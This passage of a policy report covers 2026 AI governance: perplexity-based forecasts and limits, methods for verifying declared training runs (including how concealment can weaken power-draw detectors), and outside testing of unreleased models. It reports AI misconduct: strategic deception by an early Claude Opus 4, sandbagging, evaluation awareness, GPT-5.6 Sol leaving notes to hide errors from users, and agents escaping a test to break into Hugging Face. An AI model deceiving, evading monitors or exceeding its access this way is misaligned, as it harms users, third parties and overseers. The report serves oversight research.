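Pachocki's defence is that pre-training creates abilities and later methods draw them out. GPT-4 could reason productively in steps, which encouraged OpenAI to develop the training that led to its reasoning models. On this view, perplexity forecasts what a model could do with the right post-training. That may be true, but an official preparing for a new hazard needs to know when it will arrive, and o1-preview came 18 months after GPT-4.

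In April 2026, Epoch AI tested which simple forecasts would have worked. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line and an exponential, to the early part of each of four capability measures. They compared the predictions with the models that came next, then added another observation and repeated the procedure. They judged the forecasts mainly by their error over the following six months. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, performed best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

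That result is less encouraging for forecasters than it looks, because in mid-2024 no reasoning models had been released, so forecasters could not fit a line to them. An OpenAI employee who knew about RLSlow might have expected a jump, but would have had little basis for estimating its size. Epoch also notes that the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. Other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

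### Tokenizers and test data

Two developers can't simply compare their log-perplexities, because the measure is an average per token and they may split text differently. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that a change of vocabulary can produce very different figures for models of identical capacity. One remedy is to measure the error per byte of text:

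bits per byte = L × T / (Y × ln 2)

where T is the number of tokens in the test text and Y the number of bytes. Suppose that one developer's tokenizer divides a text of 4,000 bytes into 1,000 tokens, and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.80. A competitor's tokenizer produces 1,250 tokens, and its model scores 0.70. The competitor seems to be ahead, but the first model needs 0.29 bits per byte and the competitor's needs 0.32, so the first model predicts the text better.

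The same problem might affect OpenAI's own series. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer divided the test code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code equally well would have an error of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference equals about two years of progress at the earlier rate, so an uncorrected change could have hidden real improvement in the apparently flat years. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape may be a measurement artefact. Zvi doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data.

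Microsoft has shown that a fair comparison between companies' models is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies use the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called access to OpenAI's text a special case and suggested that companies might need to switch to bits per byte and new test sets.

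Bits per byte would fix the tokenizer problem, but companies would still have to agree on a test text. A model trained heavily on code will score better on OpenAI's codebase than an equally capable model trained mostly on books. The test text might also end up in training data, especially once several companies have it. An independent organisation could hold several secret texts on different subjects and test each model itself. It would need access to the base model, before post-training, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

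The numbers are harder to interpret because the lowest possible log-perplexity on OpenAI's code is unknown. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error if that floor were 0.60, but less than a third if it were 0.40. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor, even though each small improvement could bring a larger increase in intelligence.

### A common limit based on perplexity

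Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity and other measures to set shared limits on development. A developer that reached the first limit would stop there until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had passed an agreed milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects current methods of checking alignment to become less effective as models improve, and he expects models to get better at recognising tests. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he has not proposed a value or a date for the first limit.

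A developer that learned to train the same model with a tenth of the compute could stay below a compute threshold, but its model's error would still reach the perplexity limit. Staff also measure the error throughout pre-training, so they could halt a run when it reached the limit. With a scaling law fitted to its own models, the developer could tell an authority months in advance whether a planned run would cross the limit.

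However, a limit on perplexity alone would have barely restrained progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. O'Shei argues that the checks should instead cover what a model does in isolated environments, including whether it stays within its permissions. Pachocki's "other measurements" could include such checks. A sensible combination would use perplexity to decide when a developer must stop and run tests, and the test results to decide whether it may continue. The limit would also need an agreed method of measurement, or a developer could stay within it by measuring perplexity on text that its model predicts badly.

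Getting competitors to publish comparable numbers is a more immediate problem. By late November 2026, Anthropic had not released its perplexity figures. Zvi thinks securities law may be one reason, because Anthropic recently listed its shares and is in a quiet period until 14 December. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, suspects that METR saw such figures during a review of Anthropic's research but that Anthropic removed them from the public report, though he has no private information about it.

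### Anthropic's measure of automated research

If AI is speeding up AI research, a forecast based on past progress will predict new capabilities later than they appear. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index meant to track this effect. It rates how much of the company's AI research and development its AI model Claude carries out, and how independently. Work that Claude "leads", still under human supervision, rose from less than 1% of the total in February 2026 to 26% in August.

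Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and a model might overrate the contribution of a closely related model. A constant bias can't explain the rise, though, because if the rater had wrongly credited Claude with leading 10% of human work, the February figure would also have been about 10%. A change in the rater, its instructions, or how staff record their work could have raised the figure. Anthropic could check for this by having people judge a random sample from both months without knowing the model's ratings.

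Even an accurate index wouldn't show how much faster research is going. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, but it would be smaller if Claude mainly leads tasks that nobody was waiting for.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week outside assessment of Anthropic by METR, whose researchers examined internal data on performance, compute and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the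 current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

These findings make it more likely that the rise in Anthropic's index reflects something real. They don't validate the 26%, because METR estimated the speed of progress, not the share of work that Claude leads. METR's access was also limited, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that the researchers considered most informative. If progress has doubled in speed, officials' forecasts will go out of date sooner, because a six-month forecast has to cover as much change as a twelve-month forecast did before.

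### What a training plan can predict

A training plan is most useful for forecasting scale and timing, and it is much better for this than a historical trend. Each new GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, so the trend implied about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* GPT-5 instead used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up the post-training of a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). An official who had seen the plan would have known this. Even someone who had only counted OpenAI's chips would have doubted the trend's forecast, because an Epoch analyst estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needed at least 200,000 of the company's roughly 500,000 processors.

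A model's average performance across tasks is moderately predictable as long as the training method stays similar. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), Owen extrapolated to models with ten times as much compute. His forecasts of the overall score on a collection of difficult tasks were off by an average of 6 percentage points, compared with 18 for individual tasks, because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out in the overall score. A declaration should therefore give a range for overall performance and state how much post-training the developer has planned, since a change in post-training can make the forecast useless.

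Even developers can greatly misjudge how capable their own models will be. In May 2024, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he expected Orion, a model then in training, to be significantly better than the company's last flagship. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* cites The Information's report that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that Orion might not beat earlier models at programming. OpenAI later released Orion as GPT-4.5.

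A plan justifies little more than a warning that a specific dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-protected computer systems, might appear. Predictions for single tasks often fail, so a forecast that a model will probably fall short is a poor reason to skip a test. The plan is more useful for scheduling. A developer can use its scaling law to estimate when the new model's error will fall below the previous model's, and have staff ready to test checkpoints from that point on.

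## Checking whether a declared training run is the one taking place

An inspector has to check whether a developer carried out the training run it declared, and whether it also used its chips for undeclared work. A developer could describe every declared job truthfully and still use a tenth of its chips for another one. An inspector could also confirm that every chip was busy without learning whether the declared run kept them busy.

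Finding undeclared work at a hidden site depends mainly on chip tracking and intelligence services. Inspectors have more options at a known site, but nearly all of these options require some help from the operator.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Scher and Thiergart describe a procedure that starts with a register of AI chips, their owners and their locations. Inspectors visit the sites and check the chips' unique identifiers against the register. The next step is "compute accounting", in which the operator logs what every chip does and tries to show that the chip-hours without a verified use are too few for a forbidden training run.

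Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% utilisation. In 30 days it has 7.2 million chip-hours, enough for about 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. If inspectors verify 95% of those hours, the remaining 360,000 could supply about 5 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the threshold. The site could not reach the threshold alone that month using only its unverified hours. But twenty such sites together, or one site over twenty months, could reach it, so inspectors would have to add up the unverified hours across sites and over time.

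Cloud companies already keep much of the information needed to check a declared training run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits that use allocation logs and billing records to calculate how many operations each customer's chips performed. A customer could stay below a limit by dividing its work among several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share their figures. Ansari rates cloud records as usable today but points out that they don't cover data centres owned by developers.

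### Re-running samples of the declared work

A log entry is only the operator's claim, but inspectors can check it by repeating part of the computation. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. It then commits to this record, for example by handing over digital fingerprints of the checkpoints, before it knows which segments the inspectors will choose. The inspectors pick segments at random, repeat the training from the checkpoint at the start of each one, and compare the result with the checkpoint at the end.

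*SciCheck* (2026) calculates how many segments inspectors need. If the developer fabricated a share s of the segments and inspectors re-run k of them, the chance that the fabrication goes unnoticed is at most

(1 − s)^k

If 10% of the run is fabricated, inspectors who re-run 10 segments have a 35% chance of missing the fabrication, and re-running 29 segments brings that chance below 5%. If only 1% is fabricated, they would need to re-run 299 segments for the same result. These figures assume that re-running a fabricated segment always exposes it, which was true of the fabrications that *SciCheck* considers.

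Re-running 29 segments took between one and four seconds in *SciCheck*'s experiments, but would take far longer for a frontier model. If a developer divided a 90-day run on 100,000 chips into one-hour segments, re-running 29 of them on a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would take about four months, assuming the model could run there. One-minute segments would cut this to two days, but the developer would have to save, or be able to recreate, about 130,000 checkpoints. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up at least 3.2 terabytes.

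Even an honest re-run rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because chips working in parallel can round and add them in a different order. *OVIG* (2026) notes that exact repetition is difficult in training systems built for speed, and sets a tolerance based on the variation seen in practice. Inspectors will accuse honest developers if the tolerance is too tight and accept some false records if it is too loose.

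A developer could also present a genuine training record from another model. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a procedure that checks whether the final checkpoint appears in the training record and whether the recorded steps follow the training method declared beforehand.

All of this needs a great deal of cooperation from the developer, which has to make its code, data and parameters available. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of this information to that of the location of nuclear weapons. They therefore suggest re-running the work in a data centre that both sides trust, and reporting only whether the declaration was correct. Cryptographic proofs might one day make this unnecessary by letting a developer prove that it did a computation without revealing the contents. According to *OVIG*, such proofs still require too much computation for routine training of large models.

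### Recording or restricting network traffic

Re-running can confirm every declared job and still miss an undeclared one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes finding undeclared jobs by recording a time-stamped fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a cluster. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for this traffic. Inspectors would not need to read the data when they record the fingerprint, but they would depend on the operator's cooperation afterwards.

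Scher and Thiergart also suggest making large training runs impractical at sites without permission for them. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Answering users' questions in text needs little communication between groups, whereas the usual way of training a large model needs a lot. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. The limits might obstruct legitimate work with images and video, and they would be less effective if new training methods needed less communication.

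### How much work an energy total can hide

A power meter outside the chips has an obvious attraction, since the operator can't alter its readings through software. In the simplest use, inspectors compare the total energy with what the declared work should have needed:

E = r₁ × C₁ + r₂ × C₂ + E₀

Here C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of declared and undeclared operations, r₁ and r₂ are the energy used per operation of each kind, and E₀ is the energy used for everything else, including idle chips. The inspectors see only E. If they knew r₁, r₂ and E₀ precisely, they could calculate C₂ from E and the declared C₁.

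The energy a chip uses per operation varies, so a power meter reading leaves large uncertainty about how much work the chip did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation on Nvidia A100 chips, depending on the type of arithmetic and the numbers involved. From such measurements, they calculated that in the worst case a meter reading could not exclude undeclared work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip can do some types of arithmetic faster than the declared type.

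This is a cautious upper limit on hidden capacity, and a cheater might not be able to reach it, but the researchers also constructed a case in which at least 0.41 of capacity stayed hidden. With several further restrictions, including re-running the declared work under known conditions, the limit fell to 0.059. For 100,000 chips with a combined peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, that would still allow about 4.6 × 10²⁵ hidden operations in 90 days, more than four times the EU's threshold. The A100 figures may not carry over to newer chips, but they make it hard to believe that an electricity bill could ever verify a compute limit of that size.

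### Detecting training by its rhythm

Inspectors can learn more from how power use changes from second to second. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange results, which takes less power. This cycle repeats about once a second. The chips in a system answering many users' questions don't follow a shared cycle like this.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), the same three researchers, Kimpson, Baker and Graham, tested whether a meter for a whole facility could detect this cycle. They used only simulated data. They adapted a published model of training power and built their own model of inference, the use of a trained model to produce answers.

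Their detector cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out. The rhythm of a real run wanders as chips slow down or overheat, so the detector looks for a path that stays on a strong frequency without jumping about too much. It gives each path a score:

score = (total contrast along the path − penalty for changes of frequency) / number of frames

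The detector reports training if the best path scores above a threshold. When the simulated operator made no attempt to hide, the detector caught at least 96% of the five-minute windows that contained training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test for a constant frequency caught 98% of steady runs but only 23% of runs whose rhythm drifted moderately.

The meter can be basic, but it needs to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second. The meter also has to be close enough to the chips that the facility's power-smoothing equipment doesn't remove the rhythm.

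Of eight ways to hide training that the researchers simulated, only one weakened the detector much. In its strongest form it hid up to 73% of five-minute windows. Real runs last weeks or months, however, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from successive windows. For each window they calculated p, the share of innocent windows that would score at least as high, and converted it into a weight:

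e = 1 / (2√p)

A window with p = 0.01 has a weight of 5, while an ordinary one with p = 0.5 has a weight of about 0.7. The weights are multiplied, and the alarm sounds when the product passes 1,000. Five windows in a row at p = 0.01 would trigger it.

Over 24 hours, this caught at least 87% of the hidden runs, at a designed false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent runs, or 0.15%. Nearly all the hidden runs it missed in the first day would probably never be caught, because the evidence of them did not build up over time.

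In small experiments with a model of 30 million parameters, evading detection took much more compute. The strongest concealment required 93% more to reach the same quality, and another form required 267% more. With 93% more compute, a 90-day run would take 174 days on the same chips. A government determined to cheat might accept the delay, and nobody has measured how much extra compute concealment would take at frontier scale.

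The main weakness of this result is that it comes from a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility with many chips, and they have not checked their model of inference against real power readings. Some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of documents, also has a regular rhythm. Still, in April Ansari had found no published false-alarm rate for this kind of detection, so even a simulated rate is progress.

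### Monitoring individual chips

Measurements closer to the chip contain more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. A classifier trained on such samples separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models not in its training data. Four attempts at concealment slowed training by 28% to 69%. The hardest to detect was caught 48% to 88% of the time, which rose to at least 98% after the researchers added a rule designed for it.

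Inspectors who use a classifier have to anticipate how an operator might cheat. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) instead tested a detector that learned only what the declared work looks like and flagged everything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a model with 168 million parameters. On the test day, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, including some that lasted only about five seconds. It typically caught them within three seconds.

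One false alarm occurred in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all except about half an hour of that time. Half an hour of inference without a false alarm is too little to rule out a rate of several an hour. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 monitored chips. Inspectors would have to monitor a sample of chips or respond only when many chips raised alarms at the same time.

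The detector also depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, a fault an inspector would quickly notice. Another mistake in preparing the recordings was more dangerous, because the detector then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms. Training that took place during the recordings could have the same effect. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recordings being made, repeat them on several days and regularly test the detector with known training. These tests need care too, because a faulty detector may recognise obvious training but miss hidden training.

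An alarm from this detector means the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI.

### How many alarms would be real

Suppose two of 1,000 monitored sites train covertly. The table applies the two sets of rates from the October study of facility power.

| | Five minutes, no concealment | 24 hours, strongest concealment |
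|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 96% | 87% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Covert sites flagged, on average | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Innocent sites flagged, on average | 9.98 | 1.00 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 16%, about one in six | 64%, nearly two in three |

The detector on the right misses slightly more, but its alarms are far more useful because it raises fewer false ones across the many innocent sites. At the simulated false-alarm rate of 0.15%, just over half of its alarms would be real.

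The chance of a false alarm depends heavily on how long a site is observed. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so with a 1% false-alarm rate per window, an innocent site would have about three false alarms a day. If the windows were independent, about 94% of innocent sites would have at least one. Inspectors who visited every flagged site would soon be visiting nearly every site, so they need to combine the results from many windows before they act.

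The test keeps its overall false-alarm rate below 0.1% however long it runs, provided that the windows are independent and the innocent sites resemble the simulated ones. But this limit applies separately each time the test is started. If inspectors restarted it every morning, they could expect about one false alarm a day across the 998 innocent sites, or 364 a year.

### Investigating a mismatch

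Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. The operator might have made a mistake in its log or changed a job for a good reason. Inspectors could ask for the records of the hours in question, re-run that work, recount the chips and interview the staff. If the operator refuses, inspectors learn little about what the chips did, but an agreement can treat the refusal as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may already presume that a lack of cooperation indicates a violation.

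Baker and colleagues would combine six sources of evidence, which they call layers:

- security features inside the chips, which would log what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors for physical quantities such as power
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could be enough to verify compliance on its own. Human sources are the quickest to set up. Chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but relying on them requires trusting the company that made the chips.

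The six layers are not fully independent. Both the interception devices and the power sensors would probably rely on trusted clusters to analyse their data, so a flaw in those clusters could weaken both. If two layers each miss 20% of violations, only 4% escape both when the misses are unrelated, but 20% do when both layers miss the same ones.

More monitoring also creates more opportunities for abuse. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose secrets and concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips.

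### What verified compute leaves unknown

Inspectors could not determine a run's purpose or its training data from a count of operations, even a perfect one. Training a model to design medicines could use the same chips for the same number of days as training one to find security flaws. Inspectors who re-run the work could examine the data inside the trusted data centre, but only if the agreement allows it.

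If a developer found a new algorithm that needed a third of the compute, a run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations could produce what used to take 2.7 × 10²⁵. Inspectors could correctly certify that the run was below the EU's threshold and still miss the advance. Smaller experiments would go unchecked, partly because Baker and colleagues deliberately deal only with large-scale computing. Scher and Thiergart accept that a compute limit is an imperfect substitute for a limit on danger, and expect more of the danger to come from post-training and from the use of finished models.

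Verification also depends on whether a rule bans training or only limits it. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes checking that chips run only permitted models from checking that training stays within agreed limits, which is harder but would let some training continue. The methods in the power studies are mostly useful for verifying a ban. If a site is allowed small training runs, the facility detector will pick up their rhythm too, but it can't measure their size. Inspectors would need that measurement because existing laws use compute thresholds.

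### Which tools exist now

Most of the less technical steps could begin soon. The table gives their status in late 2026 and what each requires from the operator.

| Step | What the operator must provide | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Register and count chips | A list of chips and access to the site | Feasible with existing tools |
| Account for chip-hours | Logs of what the chips did | Cloud records exist; full accounting is a proposal |
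| Re-run samples | Code, data and checkpoints | Research; needs a trusted data centre |
| Record network traffic | Access to install equipment, then help matching the traffic to declared work | Proposal |
| Limit connections between chips | Access to cables and network equipment | Proposal that uses existing technology |
| Meter a facility's power | Access to install the meter | Meters exist; detection of hidden training tested in simulation |
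| Measure a chip's current | Access to servers; for Kimpson's method, supervised recordings | Tested on single chips |
| Count operations inside chips | Chips with tamper-resistant counters | Needs research and development |
| Investigate mismatches | Records, explanations and access to staff | Inspections and interviews are possible now |

Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but Ansari considers them weak evidence if the operator is dishonest, because software can access them. He cites an estimate that secure versions would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. In his April survey, the American, European and British approaches all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, without an independent technical check.

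American lawmakers have concentrated on where chips are. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have location tracking. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, a House committee approved it in 2026, and senators included a version in their annual defence bill. Location tracking would help keep a chip register accurate, but inspectors would still not know what the chips were doing.

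David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm it. He describes himself as a non-expert, but the evidence on individual tools supports him. It is much easier to verify that a data centre is idle than to verify that one answering millions of questions a day is not also training a model. Better tools would let governments allow data centres to keep answering questions, which would make a pause much cheaper.

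## Observing unreleased models from inside the company

Inspectors who have verified every operation in a training run still know almost nothing about how the resulting model behaves. To find out before release, someone has to question the model, read the records of what it does, or talk to the people who work with it, and the developer controls access to all three.

Outsiders can test a nearly finished model, test checkpoints during training, periodically review a whole company, or work inside it as embedded evaluators. The table gives typical terms in 2026, but contracts vary a lot, and outsiders have rarely tested checkpoints throughout a training run.

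| Arrangement | Timing | Access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a nearly finished model | Usually days or weeks before release | The model, sometimes with its written reasoning or fewer safeguards | Developer chooses the tester and often pays | Often needs the developer's approval |
| Tests during training | While post-training continues | Checkpoints, and possibly training data and records of decisions | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
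| Periodic company review | At intervals, whatever the release dates | Strongest internal models and unpublished information | Company can decline or withdraw | Reviewer controls the report, but the company controls its secrets |
| Embedded evaluators | Weeks or months of continuous work | Some or most of the systems and staff that an employee could reach | Developer chooses the evaluator | Ranges from an edited summary to publication without approval |

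### Tests of a nearly finished model

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has invited outsiders to test its models before release. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave several organisations early checkpoints and some of its own results, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers working on cyber and biological risks also received versions with fewer safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Other testers could read the model's chain of thought, which can reveal sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test).

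Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It offers all of them payment, which some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. The contract excerpts it released define an unreleased model's outputs as confidential, so a tester who found something alarming in such a model would need OpenAI's written permission to tell the public. OpenAI has approved several reports, including METR's on GPT-5, but a company's right of approval matters most when it doesn't want a report published.

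Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, has one of the longest records of this work. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* lists the organisation's contributions to 16 system cards, from GPT-4o in August 2024 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. In May 2025 Apollo found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had studied before, and advised against releasing that version. Anthropic published the advice in its system card and said it had largely fixed the problem in the final model. The test was useful partly because Apollo saw a version that Anthropic could still change.

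Models have since become better at telling tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments. In May, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. Apollo points out that a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until release. More time with the finished model would help somewhat, but the model might recognise the extra tests too.

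### Testing by governments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the American government. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated the agreements they had signed in 2024. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. It concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

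In 2025, CAISI received early access to study how ChatGPT Agent was built, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two new security flaws and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. A tester who had stopped after the first result would have reported the product as safer than it was. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the reports, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

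The UK's AI Security Institute tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological misuse. TMCnet describes an ongoing arrangement in which OpenAI provided versions with some protections removed, shared internal policies, and met with the institute every week. The institute sent more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its policies, retraining models, and altering its software.

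Governments may also have information that private testers lack. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes an evaluator, Canal, who said that his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws to test with them responsibly. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against Russia and North Korea. An intelligence agency may already know of such flaws, though it might not want to share them with CAISI.

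CAISI relies on voluntary agreements, has no permanent basis in law, and is exposed to politics. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as its director after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Anthropic was showing unreleased models to the government while the two were fighting in court over other matters.

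Under Executive Order 14409, the government can get a model up to 30 days before other testers. This means fewer people have access to a dangerous model for longer, but if the developer doesn't move its release date, other testers have less time to test the model before release.

UK AISI has suggested testing a model at intervals throughout its life instead of once. A developer would run general benchmarks during training, and testers would examine the model when it passed the previous best. They would test it again after major updates, or when outsiders found new ways to get better performance from it.

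### Tests during training

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes what testing during training could involve. It argues that a finished model can hide scheming only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and people can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. A model partway through training may not yet meet both conditions.

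Suppose that, halfway through a training run, a checkpoint writes in 4% of test cases that it is complying with training only to protect some aim of its own. The final model never writes this. Training may have removed the aim, or just the habit of writing about it. Someone who tested only the final model would not know there was anything to explain.

Apollo proposes three levels of access, each of which gives the evaluator a different kind of evidence:

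- **Checkpoint tests.** The developer runs the evaluator's tests on its checkpoints and returns the results, or lets the evaluator question the checkpoints directly. Direct access is more useful because the evaluator can follow up on a strange answer.
- **Data inspections.** The evaluator examines training examples, reinforcement-learning tasks, and what the model did in them. This can reveal whether training actually rewarded scheming, which a separate test cannot establish.
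- **Process reviews.** The developer records what went wrong during training and how staff responded, for example by going back to an earlier checkpoint or adding new data.

Process reviews address the cumulative effect of correcting a model's reasoning. If staff see alarming reasoning, they might add examples of better reasoning and carry on. Each correction may be sensible, but after twenty of them the developer has in effect selected for reasoning that looks acceptable to its staff, which makes the reasoning less useful as evidence. Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how much correction is too much.

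Testing during training can run alongside the developer's work, so it need not delay a release as testing at the end might. A fixed set of checkpoint tests also reveals fewer secrets than a data inspection. For the more sensitive inspections, Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it has an interest in the answer because it intends to carry out these assessments itself. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader wanted over what users asked for. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also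 found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users. These findings make it plausible that checkpoints contain useful warnings, but they don't show that the finished models would have concealed the same behaviour.

### METR's review of four companies

Even a well-tested model can be dangerous if the company runs it in a badly monitored system. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR therefore planned to review whole companies periodically and combine the reviews into public reports on the industry. The first report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and METR published it in May.

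Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which secrets it could disclose, and then wrote the public report itself. METR also drew on a separate exercise that an Anthropic employee had started. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester inside Anthropic spent three weeks imagining that he was an evil Claude and trying to work out how to act without getting caught.

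The review asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) organises the evidence as a detective might:

- **Means:** what harmful actions the agents were capable of.
- **Motive:** whether they might attempt such actions.
- **Opportunity:** whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

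METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned another review for late 2026.

The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could decide which non-public information about itself to include, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. The report omits, without a note, interesting details that supported its main claims. METR also admits it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

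Any company could also have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing its private report. This would be a serious defect in an audit that the public relied on for reassurance. It weakens METR's conclusion less, because that conclusion was a warning and companies had little reason to hide evidence that their systems were safe.

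### The Hugging Face incident

The warning soon seemed justified. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of cyber abilities broke into Hugging Face, which hosted the answers. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the agents ran on an unreleased model and on versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, pieced together a best-guess timeline from public information, mostly from Reuters.

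| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | Agents start trying to leave the test environment |
| 11 to 13 | Agents attack Hugging Face and operate inside its systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 18 to 20 | OpenAI discovers that its own agents were responsible |
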